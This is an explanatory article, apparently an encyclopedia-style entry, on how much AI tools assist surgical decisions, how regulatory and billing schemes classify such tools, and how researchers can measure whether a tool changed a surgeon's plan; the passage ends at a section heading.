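# Degrees of AI assistance in surgical decision-making and how to measure them

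## What does it mean to say that AI assisted a surgical decision?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in surgery is mostly software that has learned from past cases (scans, patient records, videos of operations) and produces an output about a new one. The output may be a percentage, a measurement, a recommended treatment or a coloured patch on live camera video. An operation is usually called "AI-assisted surgery" whether a program measured the curve of the patient's spine a week earlier or marked where to cut during the operation.

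Most of these tools are decision support, meaning software whose output informs or recommends a clinical decision, while a person makes the decision and carries it out. Decision support can alter the surgeon's plan, which is the recorded choice at a given point about whether to operate, which operation to perform, which implant to use, where to cut, or when to change course. One patient's treatment contains a series of plans, which differ considerably in what software can contribute and in how long the surgeon has to disagree with its output.

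### From the first examination to discharge

The American College of Surgeons' *Statement of Principles Underlying Surgeon Responsibility Toward the Patient* (2026) lists the surgeon's duties in roughly the order a patient encounters them: confirm the diagnosis, explain the operative and non-operative options, assess the risk, perform the operation, direct the aftercare, and decide on discharge. In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a fever and two days of pain under his right ribs. Ultrasound shows gallstones and a swollen, thick-walled gallbladder. He has acute cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. His hospital has two AI tools. A risk calculator uses his age, blood results and other illnesses to estimate his chance of a serious complication from surgery. An anatomical overlay colours structures on the video screen during the operation.

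His surgeon first has to decide whether to remove the gallbladder, drain it through the skin, or give antibiotics. The calculator gives her a figure, say 12%, and she has perhaps an hour or two to weigh it against what she found at the bedside, whereas she would have weeks before a planned operation. Risk calculators predate AI. *AI Poised to Help CMOs Make Inroads in the Surgical Field* (Cheney, 2025) describes heart surgeons in Miami who generate risk profiles with an AI tool, where they used to rely on calculators that took inputs such as the patient's age. Other tools estimate the benefit of surgery. *AI Is "Rewiring" Neurosurgery Through Clinical Decision Support* (Peregrin, 2026) reports on work at the Cleveland Clinic, where more than half of 3,000 patients improved meaningfully after an operation to relieve pressure on the nerves of the lower back. Modelling suggested that AI-guided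 decisions could raise that share above 75%, but only if surgeons act on the output.

The surgeon must also decide when to operate. In some patients the inflamed wall of the gallbladder begins to die, a condition called gangrenous cholecystitis, and delay makes complications and death more likely. *AI accurately flags dangerous gallbladder infections early* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model that identifies this condition. For the 74-year-old, such a flag would inform whether he has surgery tonight or tomorrow. His surgeon has hours to evaluate the flag, and less time if it is correct.

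Less software is available to help choose which operation to perform. The surgeon can take the gallbladder out through keyhole incisions or a single large one, and she can remove all of it or only part. Peter Nakaji, a neurosurgeon whom Peregrin interviewed, gives a harder example. Surgeons can approach a giant acoustic neuroma (a tumour at the base of the skull) in three ways, and many specialise in one or two and prefer those. He expects future AI tools to help surgeons function as if they had the experience they lack. The surgeon has as much time as for the first decision and does not decide alone, since the American College of Surgeons leaves the final choice of treatment to the patient.

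Gallbladder surgery needs little detailed planning in advance. In other specialties, much of the thinking happens at this stage, such as choosing the size of an implant or the segment of a liver or lung to remove. Spine programs measure the Cobb angle, a standard measure of curvature, and can design metal rods to fit the patient's anatomy, as Peregrin explains, so that the surgeon need not bend a straight rod by eye during the operation. A surgeon usually has days to check such a plan and can repeat the measurement by hand. But a surgeon who dislikes the fit of the factory-bent rod during the operation has only minutes to think and may have no replacement available.

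Surgeons decide where to cut in seconds. In keyhole surgery (laparoscopy) the surgeon works from a video picture, and to remove a gallbladder she must divide the small duct that leads to it without harming the main bile duct, which drains the liver. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) reports major bile duct injuries in about 0.15–0.36% of these operations. It cites an analysis of 252 injuries that traced 97% to a visual illusion, typically one in which the surgeon mistakes the main duct for the small one. These are errors of recognition rather than technique, so developers thought a coloured picture might help. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes an overlay built at Keio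 University in Tokyo that colours an "alert zone" around the main duct green and the surface of the gallbladder blue. The surgeon should start above the green and stay on the blue. The tests used recorded video, but surgeons have begun to use colour overlays in live operations, including a bowel resection in London that Origo's *Új korszak a sebészetben* (2026) covered.

During the same hour the surgeon may have to stop or change technique. Before she divides anything, she looks for the critical view of safety, which means she has cleared the triangle of tissue beside the gallbladder, freed the gallbladder's lower third from the liver, and can see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. Severe inflammation can make that view impossible to reach safely, and she may then switch to open surgery or leave part of the gallbladder behind. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery*,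 a 2025 systematic review, lists programs that classify inflammation from images of the gallbladder, identify scarring, or predict safe and unsafe zones of dissection. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) adds programs that assess the critical view and the difficulty of the operation. Unless the patient is bleeding, the surgeon can usually pause for a minute or two to consider the output. Surgeons doubt that software can handle the hard part yet. Gazete Oksijen's *Neşterin yanında algoritma* (2026), from the paper's New York Times pages, reports that algorithms have not learned the "yellow zone" that requires human judgement. A badly inflamed gallbladder in a 74-year-old may well fall in that zone.

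After the operation, the surgeon decides whether the patient needs closer monitoring, whether a bile leak is causing a new fever, and when he can go home. The RCSI (2026), Ireland's surgical college, includes postoperative monitoring and "hospital at home" care among the uses of AI in its report on digital surgery. At this stage, the AI gives a score or an alert repeatedly over several days. The surgeon generally has hours to decide, can examine the patient again, and can reverse most of her decisions, unlike a cut made during surgery.

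### Role, effect and benefit

If the hospital reports that AI assisted the 74-year-old's operation, it could be describing the role it gave the tool, or claiming that the tool changed a decision or improved one. Each claim needs different evidence.

The manufacturer's instructions and the hospital's protocol describe a tool's role before it is used on any patient. Regulators' device categories and the autonomy levels of surgical robots both rank tools by role. A tool that recommends a whole treatment has a larger role than one that displays a measurement. A tool's effect is the difference between the plan the surgeon made and the plan she would have made for the same patient without the tool. Effect is much harder to establish than role because nobody can observe the counterfactual plan directly.

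The two can come apart completely. Say the hospital requires the risk calculator for every emergency patient over 70, and that this version also prints a recommendation: remove the gallbladder within 24 hours. The surgeon reads it and agrees. She had written the same plan in the notes twenty minutes earlier. The tool had a large role, since it proposed both the operation and its timing, and it had no effect on either. Agreement between a surgeon and a program is therefore poor evidence of influence. (She may have felt surer of herself afterwards, or explained the risk to the patient more precisely. Those are real contributions, but they are not changes of plan.)

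The overlay has the smaller role, because it colours tissue but recommends nothing, and the surgeon ignores it for most of the operation. Then, for two seconds, the green patch covers the spot where she was about to make her first incision, and she moves the instrument a centimetre towards the gallbladder. That shift could prevent her from dividing the bile duct. Most records would not show it, because the operation note would read "laparoscopic cholecystectomy" either way. The more precisely someone recorded the plan, the more of the overlay's effect can be detected.

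We don't yet know whether the shift was an improvement. If the program drew the patch correctly, the surgeon avoided a dangerous place. If inflammation had distorted the anatomy and the patch lay over harmless tissue, she may have left a safe line of dissection for one that runs into the liver and bleeds. The effect is equally large in both cases. The patient's recovery doesn't show whether she chose well, because most patients recover even after a poor choice of incision.

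Sonoda and colleagues tested their overlay by showing ten trainee surgeons 10-second clips that ended just before the first incision and asking whether an incision point in the last frame was safe. Trainees answered correctly 58% of the time with the plain video and 90% with the overlay. (The paper's discussion gives the unaided figure as 64%, without explanation.) The gain is large on either figure, but it was in agreement with experts about a still image, not in decisions made while operating. The developers had also excluded patients with moderate or severe inflammation, and only two of the ten test patients had acute cholecystitis, so the result may not carry over to the 74-year-old.

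There is even less evidence about patient outcomes. Of the 39 reports on gallbladder programs that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, 24 described only offline or internal testing, six showed that the software could run in an operating room, and one followed a tool after deployment. None showed fewer bile duct injuries. Part of the problem is that the injury is rare. If an overlay halved a rate of 0.3%, a conventional trial would need around 15,600 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The published studies are far too small to show whether an overlay does real good or modest harm.

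### Following the tool and overriding it

A surgeon overrides a tool when she rejects or alters its output. For example, if the risk calculator recommends surgery within 24 hours, she overrides it by writing "drain first, operate in six weeks". It is less clear what would count as overriding the overlay, because it proposes no action for her to decline. The nearest equivalent is cutting through tissue that the program has coloured green.

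Keeping a human in the loop is meant to ensure that someone can override the software. In this design, a person must review, approve or be able to stop what the software proposes. The RCSI recommends it for surgery in Ireland, arguing that it maintains accountability and protects patients' trust. However, the term covers very different amounts of review. A surgeon with three days to check a spine plan is in the loop, and so is one with two seconds to judge a moving overlay, but they can't be expected to apply the same scrutiny.

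Review can fail through automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it. The surgeon might see a duct-like structure just outside the green patch and cut it anyway because the patch ends there. Or she might accept a low risk score for a patient who looks frail to her. Cosma and colleagues list safeguards against automation bias among the requirements for using overlays in live surgery, along with safeguards against alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to warnings because there are too many. Because alarm fatigue can also lead a surgeon to override the software, one who overrides often is not necessarily more careful.

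### What surgeons use in 2026

The American College of Surgeons' description of AI as "a crucial part of the surgical ecosystem", in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Surgery*, is easier to defend for paperwork than for decisions. In *Artificial intelligence and chatbots in general surgery*, Lünse, Wisotzky and colleagues (2026) surveyed surgeons at university hospitals in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in the summer of 2025. Of the 323 who answered in full, nearly 87% used AI at least occasionally, most often speech recognition (65.3%) and chatbots (62.8%). The most common use of chatbots was scientific writing. Image-based diagnostics, the most common use close to a surgical decision, was reported by 39.6%. Heads of department reported using AI for surgical planning and image-guided surgery significantly more often than their juniors did. Only 8.7% of the invited surgeons responded, and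 those who like AI were probably more likely to respond, so the true figures may well be lower.

Turkish surgeons showed a similar gap between general and clinical use of AI. *Artificial intelligence in general surgery* (Çelik, Mece and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76.9% of the 364 surgeons surveyed used AI in daily life and 36.0% used it in clinical practice. They saw the most promise in preoperative planning, documentation and risk prediction, and were warier of decision support during an operation.

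Reported use of AI is much lower inside the operating room. *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) found that 79.2% of 53 surgeons had never used an AI tool while operating, and only one used one often. The sample is small, but recruitment began at a hands-on course in minimally invasive surgery, where one would expect enthusiasts, so the low figure is more believable. The surgeons looked at still images of five kinds of assistance and rated anatomy recognition the most useful, at 4.57 out of 5. Guidance on decisions scored 3.51, close to the bottom. These surgeons preferred tools that show anatomy, such as the gallbladder overlay, to tools that advise them on what to do. Robots are also less common than their publicity suggests. According to a surgeon whom Peregrin quotes, they help to place fewer than 5% of pedicle screws, which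 anchor spinal rods to bone, in North America.

Larger figures usually count something broader. In the American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report*, 72% of US physicians across all specialties had at least one use of AI in their practice in 2026. Explanations for the slower uptake in surgery vary. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* attributes AI's limited impact so far to training data, since many models have learned from only dozens of cases. *Governance Framework for Safe and Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (2026), a consensus document, points to missing rules and to ethical, privacy and legal concerns. The surgeons in the German-speaking survey complained most about software that does not connect to their hospitals' existing systems (77.1%). Use is even lower where hospitals lack much more than compatible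 software. In *Artificial intelligence for surgical care in war-torn Sudan*, a survey published in February 2026, 9.4% of respondents had ever used AI clinically.

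## How are tools classified by the decisions they affect?

Engineers, regulators and billing experts have built schemes for classifying tools like the ones in the gallbladder case. Engineers wanted to decide which parts of a job to hand to a machine, regulators needed to know which software to check before sale, and billing experts needed consistent names for services. The same tool can rank high in one scheme and low in another.

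Four tools illustrate the differences. The risk calculator in the emergency department prints only a percentage. An implant planner reads a CT scan of an arthritic knee and proposes a size and position for the artificial joint, which the surgeon can accept or edit. The anatomical overlay colours tissue on live video. Once the surgeon has approved a plan, a bone-cutting robot mills the ends of the thigh bone and shin bone by itself, while the surgeon watches and can stop it if needed.

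### Gathering, analysing, choosing and acting

The oldest scheme came from research on cockpits and air traffic control. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work shared by a person and a machine into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each function to a different extent, so a system has four degrees of automation rather than one.

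The risk calculator analyses, because it turns facts already in the record into a prediction. The implant planner analyses the scan and also chooses, since it proposes one implant in one position. The robot acts. The overlay is harder to classify because it highlights part of the display, which Parasuraman and colleagues count as help with gathering information, but also infers where the dangerous tissue begins, which is analysis.

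The scale for the choosing function has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists every option, at level 3 it narrows the list to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows her a limited time to veto. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ in when it informs her. At level 10 it acts without consulting or informing her. The implant planner is at level 4. If the hospital connects it to the robot, the two together are at level 5.

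Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to consider the operator as well as the machine. They first ask how a level of automation affects the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. They support heavy automation more readily for gathering and analyzing information than for making high-risk decisions.

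However, the distinction between analysis and choice is not always clear. If a program reports that only one size of implant fits the bone, it has only performed analysis, but the surgeon has no choice left to make. The scheme also doesn't rank tools by medical stakes, so a program that predicts migraine and one that predicts death under anaesthetic are classed as performing the same function.

### The IMDRF grid

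*Software as a Medical Device* (2014), published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, sorts software into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest). The category depends on how significant the software's information is and how serious the patient's condition is.

| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
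|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software *informs* management if its output will not trigger immediate or near-term action, for example because it only lists treatment options or collects data in one place. It *drives* management if the output guides the next test or treatment, which includes aiding a diagnosis, predicting risk and supporting the safe use of a device. It *treats or diagnoses* if someone will act on the output immediately or in the near term, by delivering therapy through a connected device or by taking the output as the diagnosis.

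A condition is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. The IMDRF associates critical conditions with life-threatening disease, major interventions, fragile patients and, sometimes, too little time for the user to reflect on the output. A serious condition progresses moderately and is often curable, and treatment is usually not too urgent for the user to detect a bad recommendation. Non-serious conditions change slowly and need only minor, usually noninvasive treatment.

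Two programs for skin lesions show how moving one column changes a tool's category. A program that maps a lesion's growth pattern and identifies it as malignant or benign is in Category IV. One that takes pictures and tracks growth, to supplement what the doctor already uses for the diagnosis, is in Category III. Missing the disease is equally dangerous in both cases, but in the second the doctor has other evidence to go on.

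The rows are harder to apply to surgery. According to the IMDRF, a serious condition doesn't require a major therapeutic intervention, which would seem to make nearly every big operation "critical". Yet one of its own examples is a program that reconstructs the airways in 3D from a CT scan to help doctors place catheters and to guide chest surgery. The IMDRF puts this program in Category II, as software that drives the management of a serious condition, because the intervention isn't normally time-critical. It puts software that plans radiotherapy for a particular tumour in Category III, because the condition may be life-threatening.

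By analogy with the airway program, the implant planner belongs in Category II, because knee arthritis isn't fatal and the surgeon has days to check the plan. Someone who gave more weight to the size of the operation could argue for Category III. The overlay drives management rather than merely informing it, because the surgeon acts on it within seconds. Its category depends on which patients the manufacturer intends it for. If the label covers both planned and emergency gallbladder surgery, the overlay takes the highest applicable category, which is III.

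The calculator's category depends on how the manufacturer describes its purpose, even if the code is identical. If the manufacturer states that the percentage guides the choice between surgery, drainage and antibiotics in acute cholecystitis, the calculator drives management and belongs in Category III. If the manufacturer claims only that it gives the surgeon background information, it belongs in Category II.

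By design, the grid excludes software that drives or controls a hardware device, so the bone-cutting robot has no category. A separate planning program would keep its own category even when connected to the robot. The grid also leaves out how transparent the software is to its user, although the IMDRF regards transparency as important to safety. The categories are not legal classifications in any country.

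### What changed in 2025

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the 2014 document without changing the grid. According to its scope section, it gives no guidance on how to classify a device. It adds a longer list of features for manufacturers to describe and extends to software inside hardware, including surgical robots.

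Several of the new features are directly relevant to the degree of assistance. One is timing, which is whether the output arrives early, midway or late in the patient's care. Triage is early, outlining an organ on a scan for later planning is midway, and proposing a treatment plan or providing image-guided control of an instrument in robotic surgery is late. The IMDRF asks how close the output comes to the final decision or action and which other steps stand between them, but it doesn't insist on the three labels.

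A manufacturer should also describe the software's role among those steps, including whether its output adds to current practice or replaces part of it, and which later steps depend on it. The grid doesn't record this role. Suppose surgeons at one hospital measure every knee by hand before looking at the implant planner, while surgeons at another have stopped measuring by hand. The planner drives management at both hospitals, but the second has no independent measurement to compare with the planner's output.

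The 2025 document also sorts outputs into interpretations or interventions (a diagnosis, a probability, a treatment plan), workflow recommendations (which scan to order, which surgical tool to use), and data such as measurements or outlined organs. It describes four degrees of autonomy. The user considers a *non-autonomous* output before deciding. A *supervised* output takes effect without the user's approval, but she watches and can intervene. A *conditionally autonomous* program acts alone only in some cases, for example by filtering out normal scans and sending abnormal ones to a clinician. An *autonomous* program affects care without any user intervention. The calculator, planner and overlay are non-autonomous on this scale, and the robot is supervised while it cuts.

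These features describe a tool much better than "Category III" does, but they don't combine into a rank, so two people can describe a tool in the same words and still disagree about how much it assists.

### When decision support is not a medical device

US law sets a threshold instead of ranking tools. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, unless it meets all four of the Act's criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The agency issued this version on 29 January to replace one that was three weeks old. The guidance isn't binding, but developers have good reason to follow it.

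**Criterion 1** excludes software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern of repeated measurements. Identifying or measuring a structure on a scan is enough to fail. The FDA counts any picture taken for a medical purpose as a medical image, which must include video from inside the abdomen. The overlay, the implant planner and the programs that measure spinal curvature are therefore devices.

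**Criterion 2** requires the software to work on medical information, such as symptoms, single test results, a radiologist's written report or a clinical guideline. Under Criteria 1 and 2 together, a program may use a radiologist's written description of a lesion but can't examine the image itself. Similarly, a single blood glucose result from the laboratory counts as information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern.

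**Criterion 3** requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement. Software meets this criterion if it offers a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, but not if it gives a single specific output or directive. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The software is still a device in principle, but the developer can sell it without going through the FDA.

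Two of the examples of this leniency are surgical. One program estimates the risk of death and complications at 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help doctors and patients plan. Another recommends a single pathway for each person with chronic low back pain, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. Both rely on records and clinical findings, and a professional reviews the output. If the transplant program also used medical images, or the back-pain program handled acute injuries, the FDA would regulate it. Surgeons often disagree about whether only one option is appropriate, and, as the National Law Review notes, the agency hasn't explained how it will judge this.

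**Criterion 4** requires that the professional be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Software with a complex or secret algorithm can still meet the criterion, but it may fail if the documentation is inadequate. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites recommends follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because the doctor can't tell which inputs it used, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables mattered for her patient.

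In January, commentators differed over where the FDA addressed urgency. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, described the FDA's concern about time-critical recommendations as spread across Criteria 3 and 4. The National Law Review's commentator thought the agency had removed most of that language from Criterion 3 and had perhaps left one instance by oversight. The text of 29 January largely settles the matter. According to its revision history, the FDA deleted a reference to time-critical decision-making from the pages on Criterion 3, as a minor correction "for alignment" with the update of 6 January. The explanation of Criterion 4 now states that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision doesn't meet that criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation.

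The FDA's examples do not always match each reason to a criterion. For several urgent programs, the FDA still writes that they fail "Criterion 3 or 4" because they give a specific output and support time-critical decisions. This most naturally means that the specific output fails Criterion 3 and the urgency fails Criterion 4. An example about insulin doses also separates the criteria, failing Criterion 3 because the user is a patient and Criterion 4 because the decision is urgent. But the entry on stroke and sepsis alarms gives a single reason that mixes the two criteria.

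Failing any one criterion is enough for software to be regulated, but it still matters that urgency falls under Criterion 4. The FDA's leniency about single recommendations extends only to software that meets all the other criteria, so an urgent program can't benefit from it. The FDA's example is a program that predicts cardiovascular events from routine data. The agency would leave the program alone if it predicted future risk in general, but would regulate it if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

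Given that example, the emergency risk calculator is probably a device when used for a man with acute cholecystitis. Its inputs are ordinary medical information, so it should meet Criteria 1 and 2, and its percentage resembles the lung-transplant estimate. If a hospital used it to plan gallbladder surgery weeks ahead, the developer could probably avoid regulation with good documentation. The FDA doesn't say how many hours would be enough time, however, and a surgeon with an hour or two could read a page about how the developer tested the calculator.

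The FDA treats urgency this way because of automation bias, which it expects to grow when people have no time to consider other information. Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their careers, and that the agency still supports its concern with a single paper from 2004. That is weak support for a rule with such wide effects, though the concern may still be right.

The threshold gives some odd results as a measure of assistance. The FDA's non-device examples include a program that offers treatment options for heart failure, including surgery, based on disease stage and clinical guidelines, provided that it also meets Criterion 4. The overlay recommends nothing, but it is a device regardless of its documentation because it analyses an image.

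### The American Medical Association's billing classes

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes US doctors use to report their services. AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts AI software into three classes by its output and the part that output plays in care, so that the code descriptions use consistent terms. The panel in charge of the codes revised the definitions in May 2026. It kept the three classes and clarified the boundaries between them, according to AMA's announcement, *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

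*Assistive* software provides clinically relevant data without deriving a score, index or classification from it or drawing a conclusion, so the physician has to interpret the output. *Augmentative* software derives a parameter that differs in kind from the input, such as a risk score. A result obtained only by adding, averaging or measuring does not qualify. *Autonomous* software derives parameters and interprets them to establish a diagnosis or recommend a specific intervention, without a physician's involvement during the process.

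The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, a physician must decide whether to implement or reject the software's recommendation. At Level II, the physician must have a reasonable opportunity to cancel an impending action, for instance after an alert. At Level III, the software starts the action automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes. The older text, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, had nearly the same levels, but its Level I software offered "options" that the physician could contest. The current text refers to recommendations of a definitive diagnosis or specific management.

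"Autonomous" therefore has an unusual meaning here, describing how the software gets from input to conclusion. A Level I program can do nothing to a patient on its own. The emergency calculator is augmentative if it prints only "12%". If it also prints "remove the gallbladder within 24 hours", as in the version that matched the surgeon's existing plan, it meets the definition of autonomous Level I. The IMDRF would still call it non-autonomous in its 2025 terms, because a surgeon considers the output before anything happens.

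The implant planner falls near the same boundary. The AMA mentions pre-surgical planning as a typical use of augmentative outputs, and a planner that reports angles and dimensions fits that description. A planner that proposes a complete plan comes closer to recommending a specific intervention, although the surgeon and patient have already chosen the knee replacement. The overlay is most plausibly assistive, since it marks tissue for the surgeon to interpret and gives no score.

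These classes don't account for danger, so an index for hay fever and an index for death on the operating table are both augmentative. The classes also fit machinery badly. The robot's milling somewhat resembles Level III because it continues unless someone stops it, but Level III software acts on its own conclusions, while the robot carries out a plan that the surgeon approved.

### Autonomy levels for surgical robots

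Robots have a ladder of their own. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six autonomy levels, which rank how much a robot decides and does without a person directing it:

- **Level 0, no autonomy.** The robot follows the surgeon's commands, as when an instrument copies the movements of her hands.
- **Level 1, robot assistance.** The surgeon keeps continuous control while the robot guides or restrains her, for example by resisting when the tool approaches a forbidden area.
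- **Level 2, task autonomy.** The surgeon starts a defined task and the robot performs it under her watch. She might mark where a row of stitches should go and let the robot sew.
- **Level 3, conditional autonomy.** The robot generates strategies for the task, and the surgeon selects one or approves the robot's choice.
- **Level 4, high autonomy.** The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision.
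- **Level 5, full autonomy.** The robot performs an entire operation without a human.

Almost all surgical robots on the US market are near the bottom of the autonomy scale. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) screened 37,981 records from FDA databases and found 49 surgical robots cleared from 2015 to 2023. It graded them on an adapted scale from Level 1 to Level 5. Of the 49, 42 (86%) were at Level 1, four were at Level 2, and three (6%) were at Level 3, the highest level reached. The counts are nearly three years old and don't include robots cleared since.

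Lee and colleagues also found that the FDA recognised only two of the 49 robots as having machine-learning capabilities, though manufacturers marketed more of them that way. Autonomy and AI are separate properties. A robot can mill bone for twenty minutes using conventional control software with no learned model.

The reverse case matters more for surgical decisions. In knee replacement with a Level 1 robot, the surgeon holds the saw and the robotic arm keeps the blade within a planned boundary. Software produces the plan by reading the CT scan and proposing the implant's size, angle and depth. If the surgeon accepts the proposal unchanged, the software has determined where every cut will go before she picks up the saw, and the arm is designed to make it harder to depart from that plan. A reader who saw only the Level 1 rating would conclude that the machine contributed very little.

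If a surgeon draws up the milling robot's plan from the scan, without any proposal from software, the robot is at Level 2 because it performs the cutting as a task, but it has had no part in deciding where to cut. A computer therefore contributes more to the plan for the other robot, which has a lower autonomy level.

The autonomy scale only partly covers planning software, because a robot that generates the plan and waits for approval meets the definition of Level 3. The level therefore depends on what counts as one product. If one company sells the planner and the robot as a single system, the system might count as Level 3. If the hospital buys them separately, the robot is at Level 2 and the planner has no level, even though the surgeon sees the same proposal and presses the same button.

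### The four tools side by side

The table applies each scheme's definitions to the four tools. Only the planner closely matches an official example, in which the FDA describes a program that builds 3D models from scans for orthopaedic planning. The other entries are therefore debatable.

| Scheme | Risk calculator | Implant planner | Anatomical overlay | Bone-cutting robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
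| Parasuraman and colleagues: function | Analysing | Analysing and choosing | Gathering and analysing | Acting |
| IMDRF, 2014: category | III if it drives emergency treatment, II if it only informs | II, or III if the condition counts as critical | III if the label includes emergencies | Outside the grid |
| IMDRF, 2025: description | Probability; early; non-autonomous | Treatment plan; late; non-autonomous | Outlined anatomy; late; non-autonomous | Instrument control; late; supervised |
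| FDA, 2026: status | Probably a device in emergencies; may escape regulation for planned surgery | Device (fails Criteria 1, 2 and 3) | Device (fails Criteria 1, 2 and 4) | Device (controls machinery) |
| AMA, 2026: class | Augmentative | Augmentative, or autonomous Level I | Assistive | No clear class |
| Yang and colleagues: autonomy level | Not a robot | Not a robot | Not a robot | 2, or 3 if it generates the plan |

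The AMA and IMDRF classifications disagree most about the overlay. It has the lowest AMA class because it gives the surgeon data and leaves the interpretation to her. On the IMDRF grid it can rank as high as the calculator, because she acts on it immediately and a mistake could be grave. Both rankings are correct, because the AMA ranks software by how much of the interpretation it does, and the IMDRF by how much harm could follow if its information is wrong.

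The regulators also disagree about nearly identical software. The IMDRF describes the 3D airway program as an aid to the next intervention, while the FDA describes its version as providing "a specific treatment directive". They differ in the same way on the radiotherapy planner. For software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose before a meal, the IMDRF considers treatment not normally time-critical, while the FDA considers the decision time-critical. The regulators therefore disagree about how strongly a tool steers its user and how long the user has to think, the two things one would most want a scheme to settle.

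A hospital can best describe a tool's role by using several of these schemes together. The four functions identify the part of the work the software takes on, the IMDRF's 2025 features show how close it comes to the final decision, and the grid shows how much is at stake. The autonomy level is useful for describing the robot but should never replace a description of its planning software.

### Intended role and actual influence

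All of these schemes rank tools by their purpose or designed function rather than their measured effect on surgeons' plans. The IMDRF's category is based on the manufacturer's statement of intended use, and each of the FDA's four criteria depends on what the software is "intended" for. If the manufacturer offers the calculator as background information but a hospital asks surgeons to justify any departure from it, the tool's IMDRF category stays the same even though its role has changed.

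The AMA comes closest to requiring evidence that a tool affects decisions. It requires documentation that an augmentative output contributes to patient management, and if the output is a new kind of index with no equivalent in clinical use, the developer should validate its "impact on patient management". But this requirement helps determine whether software is augmentative, and the class doesn't separate tools by how often they change plans. A risk score that changes one plan in a hundred would be augmentative, as would one that changes one in three.

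## How can one tell whether the plan would have been different without the tool?

The emergency risk calculator changed the plan for the 74-year-old with the inflamed gallbladder only if his surgeon would have chosen a different plan without it, and nobody can observe what she would have chosen.

Statisticians call the two plans *potential outcomes*. D(1) is the plan with the tool and D(0) is the plan without it, for the same surgeon, patient and moment. Nobody can observe both, because the notes record D(1) if the surgeon sees the calculator's figure and D(0) if, for example, the hospital's network is down that evening.

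The plan-change rate is the share of cases in which the plans made with and without the tool differ, or P(D(1) ≠ D(0)). To give it a definite value, researchers must specify what "without the tool" means, because a surgeon who loses her implant planner might measure the knee by hand or go back to older software. They must also specify how far apart two plans must be to count as different, since few surgeons would call a change of a tenth of a degree in the angle of a bone cut a new plan.

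A change can be for the better, for the worse or neutral. Suppose an expert panel, unaware of the tool's output, could compare the plans made with and without the tool in 100 cases. It finds that the tool turned 12 poor plans into good ones and 5 good plans into poor ones, and replaced one acceptable operation with another in 3 cases. The plan-change rate is 20%, but the share of good plans rises by only 7 percentage points. A study that reported only this rise would miss most of the tool's influence, including the 5 plans it made worse.

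A plan the panel prefers does not necessarily benefit the patient. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012) argue in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* that a changed plan is evidence of benefit only if the test improved accuracy and the new treatment helps the patients who now receive it. For example, MRI before breast cancer surgery finds extra tumour deposits and often leads to a larger operation, but it isn't clear that these patients do better.

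Researchers use several designs to get around the missing plan.

| Design | What researchers record | What they can identify | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan before and after the output | An initial and a final plan for each case | The observed switch rate | Careless initial plans; switches that would have happened anyway |
| Random assignment of cases | One plan per case, with or without the tool | The difference in how often surgeons choose each option | Habits that carry over between cases |
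| Random assignment of surgeons | One plan per case, with each surgeon always or never using the tool | The same difference, when surgeons use the tool on every case | Small numbers of surgeons, who differ from one another |
| Crossover with a washout period | Two plans per case, weeks apart | Differences between the two sessions | Memory, dropout and ordinary inconsistency |
| Silent mode | The plan without the tool, and the hidden output | Disagreement between surgeon and tool | Nobody sees the plan with the tool |
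| Withdrawal of a tool in use | Plans before and after surgeons lose the tool | The effect of losing it | Skills and habits that surgeons gained or lost while using it |

### Why agreement doesn't show influence

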